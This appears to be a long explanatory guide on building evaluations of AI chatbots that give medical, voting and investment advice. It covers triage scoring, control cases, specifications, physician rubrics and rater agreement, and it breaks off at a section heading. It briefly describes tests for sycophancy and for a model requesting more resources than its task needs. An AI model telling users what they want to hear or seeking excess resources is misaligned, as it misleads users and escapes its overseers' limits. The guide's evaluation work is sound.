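# Evaluating AI models as medical, voting and investment advisers

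## What is an evaluation of an AI adviser?

An evaluation of an AI adviser is a test of the advice that an AI model gives when people bring it a personal question, such as whether a symptom needs a doctor, which party to vote for or where to put their savings. It has a fixed set of inputs, a fixed way of running the model on them and a fixed rule for scoring the answers, so another researcher can repeat it, unlike an informal trial of a chatbot. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025), a guide to testing models for dangerous hacking abilities, defines evaluation more loosely as assessing an AI system's output in a specific context and under specific constraints, usually for a specific purpose. Purpose is worth including in the definition because advice that would suit a nurse checking her own judgement may be useless to a frightened parent.

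### How many people ask

Health is the most common of these subjects. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, report a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. The survey found that 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons, 25% used them to diagnose symptoms and 15% used them to help decide whether to see a doctor. KFF (2026), an American health-policy research group, found that 29% of US adults used AI for health information at least monthly in May 2026, up from 17% in June 2024. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reports in *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT a healthcare question.

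Fewer people ask about voting. Three weeks before the midterm elections, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) put the share of US adults doing so at 8%. Of that group, 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose a candidate, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a local news report on the same survey. That is about 3% of all US adults. In Britain, Yousefi, Tappin and Madsen (2026) surveyed 2,137 adults for *How AI is shaping elections* and found that 20.3% used chatbots for political information. Only 4.5% had used AI to help decide whom to vote for, though 14.1% were open to doing so.

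Estimates of how many people use AI for financial guidance vary widely. In the FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, an April 2026 survey of 5,026 people for Britain's financial regulator, 16% used AI for some personal finance task. About six in ten of those users, or roughly one consumer in ten, asked it to suggest what they should do. City AM's *Brits increasingly turning to ChatGPT for investment advice* reported a market-research poll of 1,000 adults in which 55% had used AI for financial guidance over the past year. The first survey asked about current use and the second about use in the past year, and their samples differ too, but the gap is large enough to be wary of quoting either number alone. For the US, Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* gives 18% for AI, but that is 18% of the three-quarters of adults who sought any financial guidance, or about 13% to 14%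 of all adults.

### What happens between the question and the reply

A chatbot such as ChatGPT is an app built around a language model, a program that continues text. The developer sets the model's parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, by training it on a large amount of text and then on examples of good replies. When someone sends a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The reply results from hundreds of these draws, so researchers call it *sampled*.

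In symbols, if the model assigns token *i* a raw score *z<sub>i</sub>*, the chance of drawing that token is

p<sub>i</sub> = exp(z<sub>i</sub>/T) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(z<sub>j</sub>/T)

where *T* is a setting called the temperature. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reply has got as far as "You should see a doctor" and that at *T* = 1 the next word is "today" with probability 0.6, "soon" with 0.3 and "if" with 0.1. One person in ten then reads something like "if the pain gets worse", having typed exactly what the other nine typed. At *T* = 0.5 the probability of "if" drops to about 0.02. Lowering the temperature makes replies more alike, but some providers don't let outsiders change it, and people who use the app get whatever the company has chosen.

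Besides chance, a model's answer depends on its input, which usually includes much more than the *prompt*, the text that a user sends. A *system prompt* comes before it and contains standing instructions from the company or other operator running the service, which might tell the model to keep medical replies short or to stay neutral on parties. The input also includes earlier messages in the conversation and, if the service has web search, passages from the pages found that day. Those pages are not a neutral sample of the world. In *‘Who should I vote for?’*, a New York Times article in The Philadelphia Inquirer about voters in the 2026 primaries, the political scientist Yamil Velez cautions that current tools probably favour candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media, because their views are easier to find. Campaign strategists have noticed this, and some now publish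 more material in formats that chatbots are more likely to draw on, such as bullet points.

Researchers often skip the app and send prompts through an *API*, a programming interface that lets a script submit thousands of prompts and save the replies. The API may lack the app's system prompt or web search, so the API and the app can give different advice under the same model name. An *open-weight model* has parameters that anyone can download and run, so a researcher who keeps the file can test the identical model again years later. A company can alter or withdraw a model that exists only on its own servers.

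### The five parts

Suppose a student wants to find out whether three models tell people with symptoms to seek care soon enough. The student's evaluation, like any other, has five parts: a claim, inputs, a system to test, a scoring rule and an analysis.

The claim is the statement that the evaluation's results will support or refute, such as "Model A is more likely than Model B to tell people who need same-day care to get it." A claim like "Model A is good at medicine" is too vague for any result to settle.

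To create the inputs, the student writes 40 *scenarios*, meaning cases with stated facts about a patient. Half of the patients need same-day care. The student words each scenario five ways, from terse to rambling, which makes 200 prompts. To look for bias, a researcher can instead write a *counterfactual pair*, two prompts that are identical except for one attribute, such as the user's gender or party. To test a whole conversation, a researcher can use a *simulated user*, a second AI model that plays the patient and answers the adviser's questions.

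The system is the model together with everything around it, including the version, the system prompt, the temperature, whether it can search the web, and whether it is used through an app or an API. Search settings can change what a test measures. Gekker and colleagues describe a test that asks a model to find a security flaw in some code. The model may remember the flaw if it was in the training data, or look it up if it can search the web. But with search off, the test no longer resembles a real attack, because a real attacker has the internet. The student faces the same trade-off on a smaller scale, since many real patients use an app that searches.

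A scoring rule turns each reply into a number or a category. The simplest rule compares the reply with a *reference answer*, an answer or list of acceptable answers that the evaluator chose beforehand. Longer replies usually need a *rubric*, a list of criteria with points or pass marks, which a person or a *model grader* (another AI model) applies. For the student, the important categories are *under-triage*, advising less urgent care than the case needs, and *over-triage*, advising more urgent care than it needs.

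The last part is the analysis, which uses the scores to assess the claim. The student sends 200 prompts to three models three times each and collects 1,800 answers. But the claim is about people who need same-day care, and the set includes only 20 such patients, however many times each model answers about them.

Before writing any prompts, a careful evaluator writes a *specification* that defines the property being tested and how it will be scored. Gekker and colleagues recommend settling thresholds at this stage because disagreement among experts is far less damaging during design than after the results are in, when everyone can see which threshold favours which model.

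Published evaluations have the same parts. *AI and Elections*, a 2026 report by the States United Democracy Center, an American organisation that works on elections, tested ChatGPT and Google AI on common voter questions. It measured, among other things, whether the platforms directed the voter to the state's official election website, which they did less than half the time. This criterion is narrow, because a reply could give the right polling hours without any link. But two graders would seldom disagree about it, and a voter asking about registration deadlines ought to end up at the official site.

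### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Mia Taylor, a Los Angeles voter in the Inquirer's article, photographed her ballot and asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, whom to vote for, but it declined to say. She then asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for help with strategic voting, and Claude eventually advised her to choose the incumbent mayor, Karen Bass, over a rival, Nithya Raman. In Atlanta, Chris Johnson asked ChatGPT to name the most libertarian candidate in a primary. It did not name one until he told it to go by the candidates' voting histories, and then it suggested Brad Raffensperger.

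Both chatbots could recommend a candidate, though neither did so at the first request. Two anecdotes can't establish how often chatbots do this, but they show how two testers could accurately report opposite findings about the same model if one asked only the blunt question and the other only the reworded one.

The difference also affects how to count repeated answers. Suppose a model gives adequate advice on some prompt 60% of the time, and that repeats are independent. Over three tries, the chance of at least one adequate reply is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%, and the chance that all three are adequate is 0.6³, or about 22%. The 94% matters to somebody worried about what a hacker could extract from a model, since the hacker can keep trying. A patient usually asks once, so an evaluation of advice should measure the model's tendency to answer adequately, using the sort of wording that people actually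 use.

### Knowledge, reply and decision

An evaluation of an AI adviser can measure what the model knows, how it replies to a realistic user, or what that user then decides. Reports of AI "outperforming doctors" are often about the model's knowledge, but readers take them to be about the decisions people make with its advice.

A woman's left calf is swollen, warm and sore two days after an eleven-hour flight. Together, these facts suggest that she may have a blood clot in a deep vein, which could travel to her lungs, so she should see a clinician the same day. A model easily answers an exam question that lists all these facts and includes same-day assessment among four options.

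The woman herself types that her calf has been sore since yesterday, probably from the gym, and asks for some stretches. She doesn't mention the flight because she sees no connection. The model offers three stretches and adds, in its last line, that swelling or warmth in one leg should be checked the same day. One grader passes the reply because it includes a correct warning, while another fails it because it doesn't ask any questions. The woman stops reading after the stretches and decides to wait until Monday. She went without care even though the model had the relevant knowledge and arguably gave an acceptable reply.

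The model's reply may have contributed to her decision, even though no adviser controls what people do. A reply that opened with "Is it swollen or warm, and have you travelled recently?" might well have sent her to a clinic. The questions in a reply and what comes first are part of the model's behaviour, and the surest way to learn whether they matter is to observe what people do next. In medicine, an Oxford trial with 1,298 participants found a wide gap between the medical knowledge models showed and the decisions their users made.

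People don't automatically follow chatbots' advice. In the FCA's survey, consumers who had used AI when choosing a financial product mostly compared its advice with other information, and between 14% and 25% followed its suggestion, depending on the product. Similarly, in Verasight's *Three-quarters of Americans haven't used AI to manage money or investments*, a March 2026 survey of 1,000 US adults, 25% had used AI for money matters, but only 5% had made a specific investment based on what they learned. Both surveys rely on people's own accounts of their behaviour, so the figures may understate how much AI's replies influenced their choices.

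Randomised trials avoid some of that problem. For *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, the UK's AI Security Institute recruited 2,858 people and recorded how far they agreed with true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice and vaccines. Participants then researched two of the four issues, using either a chatbot or a search engine, and rated the claims again. Belief in the true claims rose and belief in the false ones fell, by almost exactly the same amount with either tool. The institute accepts that chatbots sometimes get facts wrong, so evidently we can't directly infer how misinformed users will be from the error rate in a chatbot's replies. The sessions were short, though, and the trial tested only models available at the time and measured beliefs rather than votes.

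### Why advice is harder to test than exam answers

Unlike an exam question, a request for advice often leaves out facts needed to answer it, and the person asking may not know which fact is missing, as with the flight. Users notice the consequences. In a survey about where AI financial advice had fallen short, reported by PLANADVISER, an American trade publication on retirement plans, 36% found the advice too generic, 25% said it lacked context and 19% complained that it made assumptions. A test prompt that supplies every relevant fact doesn't test how a model handles missing ones, which is much of what separates a good adviser from a good exam candidate. The evaluator has to decide which facts to leave out and whether to give a model credit for asking about them.

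Exam questions also tend to have one right answer, while a request for advice can have several. For the woman with the sore calf, a same-day appointment with her own doctor and a visit to an urgent-care clinic are both fine, so the reference answer has to be a list. Two sensible savings plans for the same person can differ considerably. Voting advice is even harder to evaluate, because the answer depends on the voter's values and there may be no reference vote to compare with.

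An evaluation also has to account for how serious each mistake is, whereas exams usually penalize every wrong answer equally. Suppose, to simplify the student's project, that each model gives one answer per scenario, and that Model A and Model B both get 34 of the 40 right, a score of 85%. Model A's six errors are all under-triage, meaning it told six of the 20 urgent patients to wait, while Model B's are all over-triage, meaning it sent six people on needless visits. If the student judges a missed urgent case to be ten times as bad as a needless visit, Model A's errors have a total weight of 60 and Model B's a total of 6. The factor of ten doesn't come from the data, so the student has to choose it, defend it and write it into the specification.

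The person who takes the advice bears the consequences of these errors, often without realising it. In the FCA's survey, only 40% of consumers knew that they would have no formal route to redress if investment advice from a general-purpose chatbot went wrong. The scoring rule can't depend on severity alone either. A model that sends everybody to hospital never under-triages anyone, so the student needs the 20 patients who can safely wait to show that it over-triages.

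## How do you choose the question an evaluation should answer?

"Is it a good medical adviser?" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify who is asking, what they are asking about, or how bad each kind of mistake would be. Scoping means replacing it with a question that can be answered with a score. The most dependable way to find that question is to start from a decision somebody has to make and work backwards. *Designing language model evaluations*, arena-in-12-weeks' study guide to the ARENA course in AI safety, teaches this method, and Gekker and colleagues recommend it for tests of hacking ability.

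### From a decision to a measure

Gekker and colleagues show how much an evaluation can leave out once it is clear what decision it must inform. In their hypothetical example, an official must decide whether to allow the release of an AI system that might help software developers attack power stations and similar targets. The official cares only about the next year and one state, so the evaluation doesn't need a nuclear scenario if that state has no nuclear plants. The official is also worried only about insiders, who already know the target system, so there is little point in testing whether the model could teach them about it.

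The student's project also needs a decision to inform. Suppose a university welfare office wants to link to a chatbot from its health page and has three models to choose from. That decision determines the *user and setting*: an adult with symptoms and no clinician at hand types one message. The evaluation therefore doesn't need to cover nurses checking a drug dose.

Next, the student names the *harm*. A chatbot could frighten people, waste their time or suggest the wrong dose, but the office is most worried about somebody who needs a clinician today and doesn't see one. The student then writes out the *path* from reply to harm. The model treats a symptom as minor, the person feels reassured and waits until Monday, and by then the illness is worse. Writing down each step shows which one depends on the model and where something else could prevent the harm, such as a nurse's phone number next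 to the chatbot link.

In this path, the *behaviour* that causes the harm is telling a person who needs same-day care that they can wait. The *measure* is the share of answers to such people that do this. The question changes from "Is it a good medical adviser?" to "How often does it tell someone who needs same-day care to wait?" The model could also cause the same harm by failing to ask a question, but that is a separate behaviour with its own measure.

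Somebody new to a field may not know which behaviours to worry about. Willison's *Building a SNAP LLM eval* describes how Dave Guarino began evaluating advice on American food benefits. Before writing any code, he used a lot of models and noted which answers were good, "meh" or bad.

### Why each measure needs a control

The student's set includes 20 patients who can safely wait, so that the set will catch a model that sends everybody to hospital. A model can score well on any measure of a single kind of error by following a trivial strategy like this, so the evaluator has to include cases on which the strategy fails.

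*Accuracy of online symptom checkers and the potential impact on service utilisation* (2021) counted a symptom checker's advice as safe if it was at least as urgent as the case required. All 141 recommendations for patients who needed only self-care were therefore safe, because no advice is less urgent than self-care, but only 48.9% were correct.

Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, built the control into their design, which closely resembles the student's. They gave 50 cases to six models three times each, for 900 answers. They point out that sending everyone to the emergency department would get only 50% right, because half of the cases were emergencies. For each of ten conditions they wrote both emergency cases and milder ones, so a model could not succeed by reacting to an alarming word. Four of the six models recognised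 every emergency in every run, but the models' success at recognising patients who could stay at home ranged from 51.5% to 87.9%.

With the control cases added, the evaluator still has to decide how to combine the two kinds of error. By the student's weighting, a missed case counts ten times as much as a needless visit, so Model A's six missed cases total 60. A program that answers every message with "go to hospital now" would send in all 40 patients and cause 20 needless visits, for a total of 20. Model A is right 85% of the time but has a worse error total than this program.

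This depends on how many of the patients are urgent. Let *p* be that share, *u* the share of urgent patients whom a model tells to wait, *o* the share of other patients whom it sends in needlessly, and *w* the weight of a missed case. The average cost per patient is

C = w·p·u + (1 − p)·o

and sending everyone in costs 1 − p. Model A has *u* = 0.3 and *o* = 0. In the student's set *p* is 0.5, so Model A costs 1.5 per patient and sending everyone in costs 0.5. If only one in ten of the people who ask are urgent, Model A costs 0.3 and sending everyone in costs 0.9, and Model A wins easily. A half-and-half set is convenient for measuring both error rates, but it isn't a picture of who writes to chatbots. The student should therefore report the two rates first and treat any combined figure with suspicion.

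Measuring sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, requires a different control. A researcher might count how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The arena-in-12-weeks guide also counts how often the model corrects a wrong answer after an objection. Without the second count, a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score.

### Where one category ends and the next begins

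A measure also depends on where the evaluator draws the line between adequate and inadequate advice. A dispute over ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, is an example. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) had the service choose one of four letters for each case: A for monitoring at home, B for a doctor within weeks, C for a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and D for the emergency department now. The service recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies, and recommended a visit in 65% of the cases that needed none.

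The scale has no letter for "see a doctor today". In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ran the published cases through six other models. On the four emergency cases, the under-triage rate was 17% with the original exam-style prompt, 21% with a patient-style message when the models had to choose a letter, and 50% with the same message when they answered in free text. Every free-text "failure" was advice to get care the same day, which the graders had mapped to C.

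In an earlier experiment by the same team, the format had the opposite effect. One model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, sent an asthma patient to emergency care in none of 25 trials when it had to pick a letter, and in all 25 when it could write freely. Fraile Navarro and colleagues have shown that a figure like ChatGPT Health's 52% depends on the reply format and the categories, but they didn't test ChatGPT Health itself, so they haven't shown that the figure was wrong. A same-day appointment may be too slow for a severe asthma attack, so calling it under-triage is defensible if the evaluator says so beforehand.

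*How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers*, a reporting framework, has categories for emergencies, non-emergencies and self-care. It allows evaluators to class cases that need care within a day as non-emergencies if they also check whether classing them differently changes the results. The student's choice is easier because the question is about same-day care. The student draws the line between "today" and "later", and leaves out patients for whom a clinic visit today would be too slow.

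### The specification

All these choices go into the specification. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 published benchmarks (standard tests of language models) and found that 78% defined what they measured, though nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered evidence of *construct validity*, which is how well a score measures the property it is said to measure. They recommend a definition precise enough to apply, a list of what the test leaves out, and separate scores for any sub-behaviours.

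A specification should also cover what varies between prompts, how the scoring works and which result would change the author's mind. That result is easy to leave out and awkward to add honestly later. Ramaswamy and colleagues fixed eight hypothesis tests in advance and found a significant effect in one, where friends or family had played the symptoms down (or up). Readers can judge that finding fairly because they know about the other seven tests.

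The student's specification might read as follows. The office and the thresholds are invented.

> **Do three AI models tell people who need same-day care to get it?**
>
> *Decision.* The welfare office will choose which of three models, if any, to link to from its health page.
>
> *Claim.* Model A tells people who need same-day care to get it more often than Model B or Model C does.
>
> *User and setting.* An adult describes their own symptoms in one message, in English, with no clinician at hand.
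>
> *Definitions.* Same-day care means reaching a clinician, in person or by phone, on the day of the message. A reply under-triages if it tells someone who needs same-day care to wait longer or stay at home. A reply over-triages if it tells someone who can safely wait to get care the same day.
>
> *Sub-behaviours.* The student reports the under-triage rate, the over-triage rate and the share of unclear replies separately.
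>
> *Inputs.* There are 40 scenarios. Twenty need same-day care, and each is paired with one that has the same main complaint but can wait. Each scenario has five wordings, which vary the length, order and tone but keep the facts. Each model answers each prompt three times, each time in a new conversation, for a total of 1,800 answers.
>
> *Reference answers.* Before any model runs, two clinicians independently decide whether each scenario needs same-day care. The student replaces any scenario on which they disagree.
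>
> *Scoring.* Graders label the main recommendation "today", "can wait" or "unclear". Advice to go to the emergency department or see a doctor that day counts as "today". A warning added after the main recommendation doesn't change the label. A reply is "unclear" if it only asks questions, or if the urgency depends entirely on something the person has yet to check. If counting unclear replies as errors changes the ranking of the models, the student reports both rankings.
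>
> *Weights.* One under-triage error counts as much as ten over-triage errors. The student reports the combined score after the separate rates, alongside the scores for always answering "today" and always answering "can wait".
>
> *Exclusions.* The set leaves out children, pregnancy, mental-health crises, photographs, follow-up messages, cases that need emergency treatment at once, and cases whose urgency depends on a fact the person hasn't mentioned. The evaluation doesn't measure what people do after reading a reply.
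>
> *What would change the author's mind.* The student will keep the claim only if Model A's under-triage rate is at least 10 percentage points below those of both other models and its over-triage rate is no more than 10 points above either of theirs. If each of the three models under-triages in more than 10% of its answers to scenarios that need same-day care, the office will link to none of them.

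The exclusions rule out the woman with the sore calf, who typed only that it was probably from the gym, because even a clinician couldn't tell from her message how urgent the problem was. She would be included if she had mentioned the swelling and warmth. The student loses what was arguably the most interesting thing about her case, but gets a rule that two graders can apply in the same way. A test with a single message can't properly credit a model for asking a good question anyway, since nobody is there to answer it.

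The same procedure works for voting and investing, with different trivial strategies to guard against.

| | Voting | Investing |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether a library should suggest a chatbot to people comparing parties | Whether a debt charity should warn its clients about a chatbot |
| User and setting | An undecided voter who names three issues and asks where the parties stand | A person with some savings who asks where to put them |
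| Harm | The voter picks a party whose policies they would have rejected | The person loses money they needed for rent |
| Path | The model misstates a policy and the voter doesn't check it | The model suggests shares, prices fall and the rent comes due |
| Behaviour | Misstating a party's published position | Recommending risky investments to someone who needs the money soon |
| Measure | Share of stated positions that are wrong | Share of replies to such people that recommend them |
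| Trivial strategy | Saying nothing about any party | Telling everybody to keep cash |
| Control | Count how many of the requested positions the reply gives | Add people who won't need the money for twenty years |

### What to cut first

A student with a few weeks and little money should first cut the number of fields to one. Medicine, voting and investing need different experts and different reference answers, so covering all three means building three evaluations. Next, the student should cut the number of countries, because parties, tax rules and ways of seeing a doctor differ between them. A second language needs translators and graders who read it well. After that, the student can cut the behaviours to one main behaviour and its control, and leave tone, empathy and the quality of explanations for another project.

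If an evaluation has to shrink, the scenarios about the main behaviour should be cut last. Ramaswamy and colleagues covered 21 areas of medicine and four levels of urgency. They ran each case in 16 versions, for 960 answers in total, varying the patient's race and sex, reassurance or alarm from others, and barriers to care. But their finding about emergencies rests on four cases covering two conditions, and 28 of the 33 under-triaged answers concerned the same asthma attack. Cai and colleagues covered only urology but had 25 emergency cases, so they have much more evidence about their narrower question.

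### The pilot

Before enlarging the set, the student writes about 20 prompts by hand, half of them urgent, and sends each one to all three models. The roughly 60 replies are few enough for two people to read in full and label independently. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks, preferably drawn from real failures. It defines a good task as one where two experts would independently reach the same verdict.

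The pilot should show, above all, whether the labels work. If the two readers disagree about a reply, the definition probably needs another sentence. Many "unclear" replies would be a bigger problem, and a likely one, since Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that 60% of free-text answers made more urgent care conditional on something the patient had to check or report. If that happens, the student might have to allow a second message or ask a different question.

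Very high and very low scores both need investigating. If all three models get all ten urgent prompts right, the prompts are too easy to separate them, and the student needs subtler cases. If every model fails a prompt, the prompt or its reference answer may be faulty. Anthropic's engineers report that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, another test they used. A researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" because the reference answer was "96.124991…", and that some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. After the team fixed these faults and gave the model a less restrictive setup, it scored 95%.

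The controls need a trial as well. The arena-in-12-weeks guide includes an eight-prompt pilot of a test for whether a model asks for more data or computing power than its task needs. In half of the prompts the extra resources were unnecessary, and in the other half the task couldn't succeed without them. The order of the two options also varied. The model took the extra resources only when it needed them, whichever option came first, so it wasn't just favouring the modest choice or the letter A. Eight replies can't establish much about the model, but they are enough to catch a badly built test. The student can run a similar trial by checking whether each model gives different advice to the two patients in a matched pair. The student can also resend the twenty prompts with a request for a one-word answer and see how often the advice changes.

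After the pilot, the student revises the specification, dates it and stops changing it. The main set should consist of new prompts. The student has adjusted the scoring rule to fit the pilot replies, so reusing the pilot prompts would make the rule seem to work better than it does.

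## What counts as good and safe medical advice?

In the student's specification, two clinicians set the reference answers by deciding which patients need same-day care. That is enough for one narrow question. To judge more generally whether medical advice is good and safe, a researcher has to choose a standard to score it against, and the choice matters because a reply that passes one standard can fail another.

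### Exam marks, diagnoses and urgency levels

Exam questions are the easiest standard to apply. Google's Med-PaLM models reached 86.5% on MedQA, a set of questions styled on medical licensing exams, according to *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026). Newer models do so well on these exams that their marks barely differ. The questions also include every relevant fact, while patients seldom mention them all.

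A grader can check the diagnosis instead. Several diseases may explain the same symptoms, so the reference answer is usually a list of acceptable diagnoses, and a reply passes if it names one of them. But a correct diagnosis can come with bad advice. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked ChatGPT Health about patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In 5 of 32 replies, it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours rather than going to the emergency department. It had recognised the condition in those replies but called it "early" or "mild", so a grader who checked only the diagnosis would have passed them.

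Someone deciding whether to see a doctor needs to know how urgent the problem is more than the name of the disease. Many evaluators therefore compare the urgency that a model recommends with a level that doctors have agreed on. *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD*, an early example from 2023, classed each recommendation for 37 emergency-department patients as unsafe, too cautious or in agreement with at least two of three physicians. ChatGPT 3.5 gave unsafe advice for 41% of the patients and ChatGPT 4.0 for 22%.

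Newer models do better. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a November 2026 study of questions about breathing problems, scored 150 replies from each of three models. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4.7% of its replies, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 9.3% and Grok 4.1 in 13.3%. In the 50 replies per model that concerned high-risk cases, the rates were 8%, 16% and 22%. The overall rates are lower because they include many patients who could safely wait. The results also depended on the scoring rule. ChatGPT-5.5 matched the reference level exactly in 77.3% of replies, but its score rose to 88.7% when the researchers also counted alternatives they had listed beforehand as acceptable.

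### The test of ChatGPT Health

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health through its web interface in January 2026, within days of its launch, and found that it under-triaged in 52% of its replies to emergencies. It was right about 93.0% of the cases that could wait for weeks and 76.9% of those that needed a doctor within two days, so its errors were concentrated at the two ends of the urgency scale. It never under-triaged in an additional 128 replies about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta.

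The model failed in cases where the danger lay in how the illness was developing. For the asthma patient, it identified slightly raised carbon dioxide in the blood, an early sign of failing to breathe properly, but then cited as reassuring that he was "still speaking in full sentences". This weakness is real, but narrower than missing half of all emergencies. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, a referee added that varying the patient's race, sex and circumstances hardly changed the outcome, so the model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times".

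The study's finding about suicide deserves more attention than the 52%. In one test case, a 27-year-old man writes that he has thought about taking a lot of pills. A banner linking to a crisis line appeared with all 16 replies when the message listed only his symptoms and history, but with none when it also included normal blood tests. Across 14 versions of seven such cases, the banner appeared for only four versions. All 32 replies to the 27-year-old recommended the same level of urgency, which the doctors had marked as acceptable, so an evaluator who scored only urgency would have rated the replies with and without the banner as equally good.

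In their published reply, Fraile Navarro and colleagues raised a problem besides the answer format. Each case came in two versions, one with measurements such as blood tests and one without, and both had the same correct answer. But someone known to have type 1 diabetes would normally have a glucose meter at home. Telling that person to check their glucose now, and to go to the emergency department if it is high, is sensible advice that a four-letter scale can't record.

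An earlier version of the reply argued that natural conversation improves the models' performance. The team then rewrote all 60 original cases as patients' messages and let six models answer freely. Accuracy was 78.7%, slightly lower than the 81.8% with the exam-style prompt, and the team withdrew the general claim.

### Physician-written rubrics

A rubric can cover much more of a reply than its urgency. The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a similar test in Chinese, gives its size as 5,000 conversations with 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians. The median conversation has 11 criteria of its own. Each is worth between −10 and +10 points, and a model grader decides which ones the reply meets. The score for a conversation is

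score = (sum of points for all criteria met) / (sum of all positive points)

so harmful content subtracts from the top line without changing the bottom one.

Suppose a rubric for the woman with the sore calf gives 10 points for telling her to get swelling or warmth checked the same day, 6 for asking about recent travel, 5 for explaining what a muscle strain feels like and 4 for saying how to rest the leg (the points are invented). A reply that does everything except give the warning scores 15 out of 25, or 60%. A reply that gives only the warning scores 40%, even though it is the one that might get her to a clinic. Less important criteria can together outweigh an essential one, and giving the essential one more points reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. An evaluator who thinks a criterion is essential should fail any reply that doesn't meet it.

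HealthBench Consensus, a subset of HealthBench, is limited to 34 high-impact criteria that several physicians validated. Another subset, HealthBench Hard, contains 1,000 conversations on which the leading models of 2025 scored only 32%.

Its successor, HealthBench Professional, covers clinicians' questions. *MDIA* (2026) reports that OpenAI selected the 525 tasks from 15,079 conversations, and that ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0% while answers written by physicians scored 43.7%. The physicians' score is probably due in part to busy doctors writing down fewer things than a rubric lists, and it doesn't mean that they get most things wrong. A longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion, so the official score is adjusted for length, a method *InclusionMed* (2026) also uses.

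OpenAI still reports HealthBench results for new models, and its safety report *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) adds a section on MentalHealthBench. The company thus wants its own models to do well on a test it designed. Because HealthBench's conversations and rubrics are public, others can rerun the test, but developers can also tune their models to it.

### How far doctors agree

Every standard other than the exam depends on doctors' judgement, so evaluators have to turn several opinions into one reference answer. Usually the doctors rate each case independently, and the evaluators then apply a rule, such as majority or unanimity. Alternatively, the doctors can discuss the cases they disagree on, or the evaluators can accept two answers. Ramaswamy and colleagues accepted two neighbouring urgency levels for half of their 60 cases.

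The share of cases on which doctors agree can be flattering, because two people who labelled cases at random would sometimes agree. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

where p<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and p<sub>e</sub> the agreement expected by chance. Suppose the student's two clinicians agree on 36 of 40 scenarios, or 90%. If each calls half of the scenarios urgent, chance alone would give 50% agreement and kappa is 0.80. If each calls only four of them urgent, chance would give 82% and kappa falls to 0.44, though they still agree on 36.

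Ramaswamy and colleagues report a kappa of 0.90 among three physicians, using a version of the statistic for more than two raters. This is very high, but all three physicians co-wrote the study and worked from guidelines that one of them had compiled. Their agreement shows that the labels follow from those guidelines, but not that other doctors would choose the same labels. A physician on Fraile Navarro's team, for example, did not think that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department. One dissenting doctor doesn't overturn a label based on guidelines, but most of the under-triaged emergency replies concern that patient, so the under-triage result depends heavily on that label.

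Doctors agree less when they judge free text. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians about whether a reply met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The rate was 25.8% for criteria about emergency referrals and 30.0% for those about seeking more context. Most of the variation in verdicts was particular to the case, while differences between individual physicians, such as how strictly they graded, explained only 2.4%.

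A rough calculation shows what this does to a score. Assume that each criterion has one correct verdict, that each doctor misses it with probability *e*, and that doctors err independently. Two doctors then disagree with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). Setting this to 0.225 gives *e* ≈ 0.13. If a model's true accuracy is *a*, its measured accuracy against one doctor's verdicts is

measured accuracy = e + (1 − 2e)·a

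A perfect model would therefore score about 87%, and a true gap of 10 points between two models would shrink to about 7.4. Using the majority verdict of three doctors would cut the error rate of the reference answers from 13% to about 5%. It would not help with questions that have two defensible answers, because the calculation assumes that each question has one correct verdict. Differences of a point or two between models can easily be smaller than the uncertainty about what the doctors meant.

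Borgohain and Mariathas also found that doctors split on 28.0% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or lacked information, but on only 13.4% of those where the medicine itself was uncertain, hardly more than the 13.2% for cases with no marked uncertainty. Supplying the missing facts should reduce disagreement, but realistic prompts leave facts out, so the prompts most like real life are also the hardest for doctors to grade consistently. Evaluators could instead give the doctors a fuller description of the patient than the model gets, and ask them what a good adviser would do with the shorter message.

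The student avoids the problem by replacing any scenario on which the two clinicians disagree. This makes the labels cleaner but removes borderline patients, who may be the ones most in need of good advice. The student should at least report how many scenarios they replaced.

### Harm by commission and by omission

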